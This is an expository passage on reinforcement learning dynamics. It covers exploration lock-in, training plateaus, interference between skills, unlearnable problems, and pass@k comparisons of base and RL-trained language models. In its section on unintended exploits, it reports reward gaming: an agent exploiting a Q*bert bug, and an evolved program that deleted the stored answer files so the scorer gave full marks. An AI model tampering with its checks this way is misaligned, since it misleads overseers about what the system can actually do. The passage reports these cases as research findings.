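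These results are strong evidence that finding the first success was the main obstacle. Go-Explore used random actions to explore, so its advantage came from remembering promising situations and returning to them. Restoring a saved state helps considerably, but agents outside simulators can rarely do it. A version that had to play its way back still averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, using the same extra information about position and keys. Its learned policy also discovered over four times as many situations as random actions did, because it could reuse skills it had already learned, such as crossing an obstacle.

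### How an early find can block a better one

Earlier learning can also narrow the search. Suppose that a starting policy tries a mediocre strategy in 10% of its attempts and a better one in 0.1%. The mediocre strategy will almost certainly succeed first, and training will make it more common. By the time it accounts for 99% of attempts, all the alternatives, which used to make up 90%, must share the remaining 1%. If they shrink in proportion, the frequency of the better strategy becomes

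$$0.001 \times \frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx \frac{1}{90{,}000}$$

The agent would originally have tried the better strategy once in 1,000 attempts. Once it chooses the mediocre strategy 99.9% of the time, it tries the better one only once in 900,000. Even without ever failing, the better strategy becomes this rare because the mediocre one worked first.

In practice, the alternatives won't all become rarer to the same degree. A strategy that starts with the same steps as the mediocre one may become more common, with the mediocre one serving as a stepping stone, but one that requires the opposite actions will become rarer than calculated.

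In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft. To discover that they are worthwhile, it would have to build them and use them skilfully over thousands of steps. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as a vicious cycle, in which the strategies an agent neglects come to seem less and less effective.

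AlphaStar's developers used human games to get around this. They first trained the system to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for moving too far from this imitation policy. They also sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's choice of units and buildings. The table shows the agents' Elo ratings as the developers added these measures one at a time. A higher rating means more expected wins.

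| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent trained by self-play but was still weaker than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II, which was rated 418, so competition alone was not enough here. The table also shows that starting from imitation of human games was not enough. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation, and another 520 when the developers kept pulling the agent back toward human strategies. This fits the idea that without this pull, training abandons useful alternatives too early. These tests used one map, one matchup and a limited amount of training, so they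 don't rule out that an agent without human games would eventually catch up.

The order of discovery can matter even when an agent earns a bonus for exploring. In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) imagine a locked door at the end of a hallway and a key somewhere else. If the agent explores the hallway thoroughly before finding the key, it no longer earns a novelty bonus for going back, and it may never learn to open the door. They therefore reset the bonus at the start of each game, and their agent reached a median score of 3,500 on Montezuma's Revenge over 25 runs. Without the bonus, the same learning method found the game's first key in only a handful of episodes, too few to show up in its overall results.

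### When the data are there but the agent cannot use them

An agent's past can also impair its learning by changing the network itself. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. In one experiment, they updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on 100 data points it had collected, then returned to normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

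That is far more repetition than anyone would use in practice, but in a second, less extreme experiment, the agent still performed poorly with nine updates per step. A new agent with a fresh network was then given the first agent's stored experiences. It improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the first agent had collected everything it needed but failed to learn from it.

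Nikishin and colleagues therefore periodically reset part or all of the network while keeping the stored experiences. On a set of 26 Atari games, a typical score rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human 1. Resets also helped with several robot-control tasks, though not with those the agent already learned reliably.

If a fresh network can learn from the old data, then a long wait for a new strategy was not due to a lack of exploration. The finding applies less directly to hide-and-seek or to most language-model training, where policy gradient methods use each batch of attempts for a few updates and then discard it. Agents trained this way have less opportunity to overfit to their earliest experiences, but they also lose any rare success they don't learn from at the time.

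### Exploits that nobody intended

Accidental discoveries best show how much can depend on a single find. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on the Atari game Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which tests many randomly altered copies of a policy and combines the best ones. Like policy gradient methods, it can build only on behavior that has been tried, in this case by one of the copies.

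One agent completed the first level of a game and then jumped around, apparently at random. A bug kept the game from moving on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to almost a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, reports that the previous record was about 24,000 and that even the game's original developers did not know of the bug.

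Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same method three times on this game, and the final policies averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. The agent triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 test games, which is consistent with the highest average. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely the discovery was, but the method and training time were the same each time, so chance must account for much of the difference.

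*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment that evolved computer programs and scored them by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and the others. Because this single action changed the whole population's scores, the jump required no gradual build-up of skill.

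### Whether large runs average out luck

One objection is that modern training runs are so large that luck should hardly matter. A run that makes a million attempts between updates will still try the 1-in-90,000 strategy about 11 times per update. Each time, the strategy will earn more reward than the mediocre one, so training will make it more common. On this view, small experiments exaggerate the importance of early finds.

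The objection is right about many tasks. Stanton and Clune compare published results for Ape-X, which explores by random actions but trained on 22.8 billion Atari frames. On Seaquest, where rewards are frequent, Ape-X scored about 393,000, while the other systems listed, trained on 200 to 640 million frames, all scored below 20,000. The best run of Stanton and Clune's system reached about 80,000. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, Ape-X scored only 2,500, less than the 3,439 that an agent with a novelty bonus reached in 400 million frames. More attempts helped enormously when partial successes were common, but they could not make up for undirected search when success required a long, exact sequence of actions, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

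OpenAI Five, a system that beat professional players at the team video game Dota 2, provides evidence on both sides. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a powerful creature called Roshan that the agents could not defeat early in training. By the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. The developers then gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so the agents sometimes met a version weak enough to kill, which served as a stepping stone.

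The agents also developed a habit of moving in a group of five along one path, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere. The developers thought the agents were stuck and began assigning them to different paths. A later comparison showed that this made little difference and may not have been necessary. Agents that seem locked into a behaviour may therefore abandon it without intervention.

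The team found a third case when it repeated the training. In the original run, it had introduced an item called Divine Rapier late, after the agents were already sharing all their rewards. In the repeat, the item was available from the start. The agents' skill declined when they began using it, while skill kept improving in a run without the item. The team suspects that Rapier made rewards too unpredictable for the critic, because a player who dies drops it and enemies can pick it up. The order of events still mattered at this scale, probably more because it affected learning than because it affected whether the agents found the item.

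With large samples, whether an agent encounters a fairly common strategy no longer depends on luck. Large samples do much less to reduce the role of luck in finding strategies that training has made extremely rare, or in choosing between equally good ones. For example, separate runs of AlphaZero settled on different chess openings.

### Loss of diversity in language models

Language models start with a wide range of behaviour, so the main concern is how quickly training narrows it. Researchers usually measure this by entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options. For one token it is

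$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and researchers average the result over many positions. In a search agent that *What Broke & Why* (2026) follows through training, entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The change looks small, but it applies to every token. If we treat $e^{100H}$ as the effective number of ways to continue for 100 tokens, that number fell from about 150 million to about 1,100.

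The cause of this fall in entropy is the same as in the lock-in calculation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, the ones that training makes more likely. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy gradient methods reduce entropy during ordinary training. Numerical precision also affects how fast it falls. Models trained with the paper's methods for preserving entropy performed better and were easier to train further on new tasks.

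The narrowing can also spread from one problem to another. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), as a model settles on answers to the problems it can solve, its answers to unsolved problems become less varied too. Success on easy problems may therefore reduce the chance of a first success on hard ones. In the paper, adding a bonus for final answers the model had rarely given improved pass@k at every number of attempts tested. Falling diversity may also help explain why some models use tools early in training and later stop.

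Some runs stall at about the time their entropy runs out. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run had lost most of its entropy by about step 175, and its test score levelled off around the same point. A run that controlled entropy kept improving. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training results:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is performance, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. If the formula held generally, a model would gain performance only by using up entropy, and would reach a ceiling of $b - a$ when none was left.

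Later results show that the link between entropy and performance does not hold generally. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a set of 500 competition problems. Preserving more entropy did not consistently improve accuracy. This makes sense if performance depends on whether the remaining variety includes useful alternatives, because entropy also counts differences in wording and mistakes.

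One of the methods intended to preserve entropy failed. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 60.8% of the problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped marking a final answer in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most updates had no reward signal, and the model no longer produced the correct answers it could have relearned from.

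## Plateaus and jumps in gradient learning

Some plateaus occur because the agent hasn't yet had its first success, but an agent that already succeeds occasionally can also improve slowly for a long time and then very quickly. According to the gradient-dynamics explanation, the learning rule itself produces this pattern, so performance can jump without a sudden discovery.

### The two-action case

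Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. Its policy is a softmax, the standard way of turning adjustable scores into probabilities. If the scores are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the probability of the right action is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}}$$

The average reward is simply $p$, so policy gradient moves each score in proportion to its effect on $p$. A small increase in $\theta_1$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase, and a small increase in $\theta_2$ lowers it by the same amount. The two scores therefore move apart at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. Converting this back into a change in probability brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ a second time:

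$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $t$ is training time, the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The formula uses the exact gradient, as if every update averaged over infinitely many attempts, so luck plays no part. The time needed to get from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(p_1) - F(p_0)\big], \qquad F(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
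|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 13 |

When $p_0$ is small, the $1/p$ term dominates and the plateau lasts about $1/(2p_0)$ units. An agent that starts at 0.001 spends half the plateau getting to 0.002, a change too small to notice on most performance graphs. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 then takes 13 units regardless of the starting point. The graph looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, although the agent found nothing new during the jump.

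The rate contains $p^2$ for two reasons. The agent produces a useful example only when it picks the right action, which happens with probability $p$, and a change in a score has little effect on a probability close to zero. Supervised learning removes the first factor of $p$ because it supplies the right action every time. The rate becomes $2p(1-p)^2$, and getting from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 2.4 units instead of 500. The plateau is therefore long mostly because the agent has to generate its own successes.

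With groups of 16, GRPO cuts the early plateau to roughly a quarter of its length by giving extra weight to the only success in a group. But its length still grows in proportion to $1/p_0$.

### Long tasks made of familiar steps

Most of the behaviour that needs explaining takes many steps. Huang and colleagues analyse a task in which the model receives a starting state and $L$ operations to apply in order. It writes down each intermediate state but earns a reward only if the final state is right.

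Their model is a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One part already applies any single operation almost perfectly, and the researchers freeze it. The other part, the attention layer, has to learn which operation in the prompt belongs to which step. At first it gives every operation equal weight, so the model can do each step but can't combine them.

Let $\Delta$ be roughly the probability of getting one step right. (Strictly, it is how much more probable the right next state is than an unrelated one.) Once the attention layer has begun to favour the right operations, the success rate on a problem of length $L$ is about $\Delta^L$, plus a small chance of guessing the answer, and the gradient is proportional to

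$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

The first factor keeps the gradient small until the individual steps are reliable, and the second shrinks it again as the steps approach perfect reliability. The table gives $\Delta^L$ for three lengths.

| Accuracy of one step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

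The table assumes the same step accuracy at every length. In the actual model, step accuracy starts lower on longer problems because attention is spread over more operations.

Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can learn problems up to length $C_B$, which depends on how strongly the frozen part responds to the right operation. Beyond $2C_B$ steps, an untrained model succeeds no more often than chance, and its gradient is exponentially small in the length $L$ because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with $L$. They also prove that supervised training, which gives feedback on every step, can learn problems longer than this limit.

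### How easier problems help with harder ones

Reinforcement learning can also get past the limit if the training set mixes long and short problems, because the same attention layer serves every length. Training on short problems improves the layer's ability to find the right operation, and continues to do so after the model solves nearly all of them, because $1 - \Delta$ is small but not yet zero. Long problems need the same skill, which improves while the score on them is still flat. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone scheduling it.

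How smoothly it progresses depends on the gaps between lengths. Suppose that each length in the mixture, $L_{k+1}$, is $R$ times the previous one, $L_k$. The longer problems begin to drive learning at about the point where

$$(\Delta_{L_{k+1}})^{L_{k+1}} \approx 1 - \Delta_{L_k}$$

When the gap between problem lengths is small, the model starts to learn longer problems while the shorter ones still provide a strong gradient, so progress continues from one length to the next. When the gap is large, the model must first become nearly perfect on the shorter problems. By then their gradient has almost vanished, so the last improvements come very slowly.

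The paper's two main theorems measure the wait from mastery of one length (99% success) to visible progress on the next (1% success). If $R$ is large, meaning that it grows with the size of the problem, the number of updates is

$$\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) \cdot d^{\,C_B - 1}$$

where $d$ is the number of possible states, $L_{\max}$ the longest length and $\eta$ the step size. The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. If $R$ is a constant of at least 2, the wait is at most

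$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) \cdot d^{\,\frac{C_B R}{C_B + R} - 1}$$

In both cases the wait grows as a power of $d$, but the exponent is lower for small gaps. If $C_B$ were 4, the exponent would be 3 for large gaps, 1 for $R = 4$ and 1/3 for $R = 2$. (The proofs assume a sufficiently large $C_B$ and let $d$ go to infinity, so these numbers only illustrate the trend.) Once progress on a length is visible, mastery takes at most about $L_{\max}L_{k+1}/\eta$ updates, again leaving out logarithmic factors. This is far shorter than the large-gap plateau, so the curve seems to jump.

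Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network close to the one in the theory. When trained on problems of one length at a time, the network learned 5-step problems but stayed on a plateau with 15 and 45 steps. With a mixture of all three lengths, progress spread from the shorter problems to the longer ones. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run, which confirms the plateau but not the jump that should end it.

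They then trained two language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to multiply numbers of equal length, rewarding only exactly correct answers. The smaller model passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but was still at zero after 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers alone. The larger model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers when trained on each length separately.

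In the mixtures of lengths, the smaller model trained on either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9. The larger model trained on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. When the gaps between lengths were small, accuracy on each length started rising soon after accuracy on the one before it, and even the hardest length began to improve. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the second length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero throughout.

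The smaller model provides the fairer comparison because nine digits was the hardest length in both of its mixtures. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the large-gap mixture and only a seventh of the other, so the failure was not due to a lack of practice on them. The larger model's mixtures differed in difficulty as well as gap size, since 18-digit multiplication is harder than 10-digit multiplication.

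In the theory, hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. The paper acknowledges that real hard problems may also need rarer skills or appear in unfamiliar contexts. The theory doesn't cover planning or search, and it uses exact gradients. A real run with eight attempts per problem would usually get no signal from a problem whose exact gradient is tiny, so real plateaus could last longer than the theorems imply.

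### When one skill holds back another

In Huang and colleagues' model, problems of every length improve the same skill, so easy problems can only help. But skills that share a network can also interfere with each other. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied the simplest such case, an agent that faces two situations, each with its own correct action. The network has separate parameters for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both.

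Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Under exact policy gradient,

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2$$

and the equation for $J_2$ is the same with the labels swapped. The first term is the two-action formula from above. The second is the interference: learning either skill moves the shared parameter in the direction that harms the other. While both probabilities are small, a skill gets worse whenever the other is more than about twice as likely to succeed. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all learning.

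Suppose the first skill starts at 10% and the second at 1%. By the time the first reaches 90%, the second has fallen to just over 0.1%. Since the length of a plateau is proportional to $1/p$, the second skill's plateau is now at least eight times as long as it would have been if the agent had learned that skill alone. Although the agent practises both skills throughout, its overall score rises, stalls for a long time and then rises again.

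Schaul and colleagues show that very flat plateaus require both interference between skills and an agent that learns from its own behaviour. The plateaus became much rarer when the two skills had separate networks, and disappeared when the agent collected data by acting at random or learned from labelled answers. With eight interfering skills instead of two, the agent typically learned about three together and then most of the others one at a time, and the successive plateaus grew exponentially longer.

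The researchers suspect that similar interference causes plateaus in Atari games, for example between eating pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. They did not test this, and they stress that many complex tasks show no plateaus. Learning one skill can also improve features that another needs, so interference isn't inevitable.

More recent studies have found similar effects in language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, with or without 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then levelled off below what the model reached when it trained on the hard problems alone. After training with added problems that it solved about 60% of the time, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

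They also trained a model on just one hard and one easy problem. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem and stalled on the hard one. When they were closely related, it learned the hard problem, but took many more updates than when it trained on that problem alone. This conflicts with a simple reading of the implicit curriculum, in which easier problems always help. *RL Grokking Recipe* likewise reports that adding loosely related families of problems does not reliably smooth learning. The most likely explanation is that easier problems help when they exercise a skill the model still lacks for the hard ones, as shorter multiplications do, and otherwise compete with them.

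Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured this competition across a large mathematics dataset. As training went on, updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. Average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but after about 300 updates the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. Checkpoints with more interference tended to show a larger fall in the number of problems solved within 128 attempts, but this correlation doesn't establish that interference caused the whole decline.

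### Slow escape from a mediocre policy

The two-action formula also applies to an agent that has settled on a mediocre strategy. If the better action earns $g$ more than the other, the rate becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2g\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

In the earlier lock-in example, training had reduced a better strategy to one attempt in 90,000. If that strategy earns 0.1 more than the mediocre one, raising it to 10% of attempts takes about 450,000 units, even with exact gradients. A very large batch ensures the agent keeps trying the better strategy, but the policy still changes slowly.

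In tasks with many states, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions per state and proved that policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall from the best possible return down to 0.07. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent.

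The policy starts by choosing all actions equally often, episodes start equally often in every state, and the gradient is exact, so the delay is not an exploration problem in the usual sense. It comes from a chain of states in which the number of updates needed to learn each state is at least about the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The $1/p$ rule suggests why. Until the agent learns what to do later in the chain, the right action can look worse than it is, and training then makes it rarer. The agent has to recover from a much smaller probability.

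Li and colleagues designed this task as a worst case, so their result does not show what usually happens. It also applies only to plain policy gradient. A variant called natural policy gradient adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy, and the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states. In the two-action case with rewards of 1 and 0, $p$ grows at rate $p(1-p)$. Getting from 0.001 to 0.1 then takes 4.7 units of time and getting from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 4.4, so the long plateau disappears.

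PPO, the method used in hide-and-seek, approximates natural policy gradient, so the extreme delays in Li and colleagues' proof may not carry over to hide-and-seek. But even natural policy gradient needs samples of the right action to estimate that action's value, so it still has to wait for a first success.

### Simple policies before better ones

An agent can also stay on a plateau while succeeding fairly often. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese sooner earned more reward. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere.

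The researchers measured regret, which is how far the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. They could calculate it exactly because the environment has only 14,520 states. Regret fell in steps, and each plateau corresponded to a recognisable strategy:

- In phase 1, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- In phase 2b, it still moved only up and left, but passed through the cheese if the cheese was on the way to the corner.
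- In phase 3, it took a shortest path to the cheese.

Another strategy, phase 2a, headed straight for the corner and ignored the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues explain the order as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They extend a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of

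$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. A policy has low complexity if many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well. With little data, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. But the regret term grows faster, so a better and more complex policy takes over at a critical amount of data $n^*$, given by

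$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

The switch can be sudden because the learner's preference depends exponentially on these values. A smaller difference in regret makes it come later.

In 25 runs with different seeds, the average estimated complexity was 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3, with sharp rises at the transitions. The timing also partly fits the theory. When the discount factor was closer to 1, the mouse took longer to reach phase 2b. A ten-step delay reduces the discounted reward by about 26% with a factor of 0.97 but only about 10% with 0.99, so a more direct route gave less benefit at the higher factor. In some settings with a factor of 0.99, the mouse skipped phase 2b, going straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

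This gives a reason for plateaus other than rare success, since a mouse that moves up and left reaches the cheese quite often. It also implies that simple strategies should appear before complex ones. But the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and how it relates to gradient-based training is still an open problem. The experiment also did not rule out other causes. A policy that responds to the position of the cheese is more complex on almost any measure, so complexity would probably rise at these transitions even if something else triggered them.

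Estimated complexity also fell gradually during the later part of phase 3, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

### Problems that stay unlearned

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that stayed on a plateau even though the model sometimes solved them, which suggests that rare successes are not the only obstacle. They looked at mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time once the model's accuracy on separate test problems had levelled off. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that behaved the same way in three separate runs.

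| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The remaining 9% to 22% of the hard problems did not fall consistently into one group.

The rarity of correct answers does not seem to explain why these problems went unlearned. In the two-action model, a guaranteed supply of correct examples removes most of the plateau. The researchers created such a supply by drawing many more samples and reusing old correct answers, so that each problem contributed one correct answer for every seven wrong ones, but the unlearnable problems still did not improve. They also did not improve when the smallest model learned directly from correct solutions written by a larger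 one. Loosening the limits on how far each update could change the policy made no difference, and the researchers found little sign that gradients from wrong answers were cancelling those from right ones.

The correct answers to these problems produced gradients unlike those of other problems, so progress elsewhere did not carry over to them. Many of the correct answers also came from faulty reasoning. In one example, the model found the right volume of a solid by treating it as a square and multiplying by an unjustified factor. Reinforcing such an answer does not teach the model a method that will work again. In Huang and colleagues' theory, lucky guesses on long problems likewise earn rewards but provide no useful direction for learning.

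Chen and colleagues also had another model write similar problems and simpler subproblems. The smallest model learned the subproblems easily but still made little progress on the original problems. Learning the easier problems first did not help either.

"Unlearnable" may be too strong a word, since whether a problem counts as unlearnable depends on when training stops. With longer training, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply, but accuracy on the separate test problems fell at the same time, which suggests memorisation. The experiments also covered only mathematics problems and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

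Chen and colleagues suspect that the models had poor internal representations of these problems before reinforcement learning began. As evidence, they compared a Llama model with two versions trained further on 20 billion tokens of text. In both versions, the gradients of hard problems were more like those of other problems than in the original model. They did not test whether reinforcement learning could then solve the problems that were still unlearned.

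## Capabilities inherited from pretraining

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve a problem seems to depend partly on the state of the model beforehand. One explanation of emergence is the much stronger claim that pretraining leaves a model with many behaviours, many of them rare, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes the useful ones common. A behaviour that seems to appear during reinforcement learning would then have been present from the start, in perhaps one answer out of a thousand.

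The same view would explain much of the timing. In the two-action case, the length of the plateau was inversely proportional to the starting probability of the right action. Pretraining sets that probability in a language model, so text that made a rare behaviour a hundred times more likely would shorten the plateau to about a hundredth of its length.

### Measuring what a model can already do

An ordinary accuracy score can't test this, because a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts hardly affects it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

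$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, 126 of the 252 possible selections leave it out, so pass@5 is $1 - 126/252 = 0.5$.

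Pass@k can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

After training, the model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem at all.

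### Before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks. They also tested programming and problems that include images, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

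The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually caught up with or overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts ($k = 128$). Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tracked both measures during training.

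| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of them that the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly shrank.

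The problems that models solved after reinforcement learning were mostly ones they could already solve before it. A 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and the trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The trained model had solved six, and four of those had valid solutions.

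The paper's claim that base models consistently win at large $k$ is a little too strong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model reached 96.2% at $k = 256$, and models trained with six different methods all scored slightly higher, between 96.4% and 97.4%. Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence for or against new abilities. Other researchers dispute the general conclusion, citing experiments in which reinforcement learning appears to reach solutions that the base model lacks.

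Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a language model close to the text it already tends to produce because the number of possible texts is vast. A random departure from what pretraining made likely is almost always nonsense and earns no reward. Imitation doesn't have this restriction. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every $k$ (the number of attempts allowed per problem), so the network could do more than reinforcement learning had trained it to do.

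### The problems that training fixes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 random attempts at each problem from the original model.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
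|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model had solved every one of these problems at least once, and on average it was right in nearly a quarter of its attempts, so training could start improving on them immediately. The result is weaker evidence about hard problems, because a model that is already right a quarter of the time has little left to discover.

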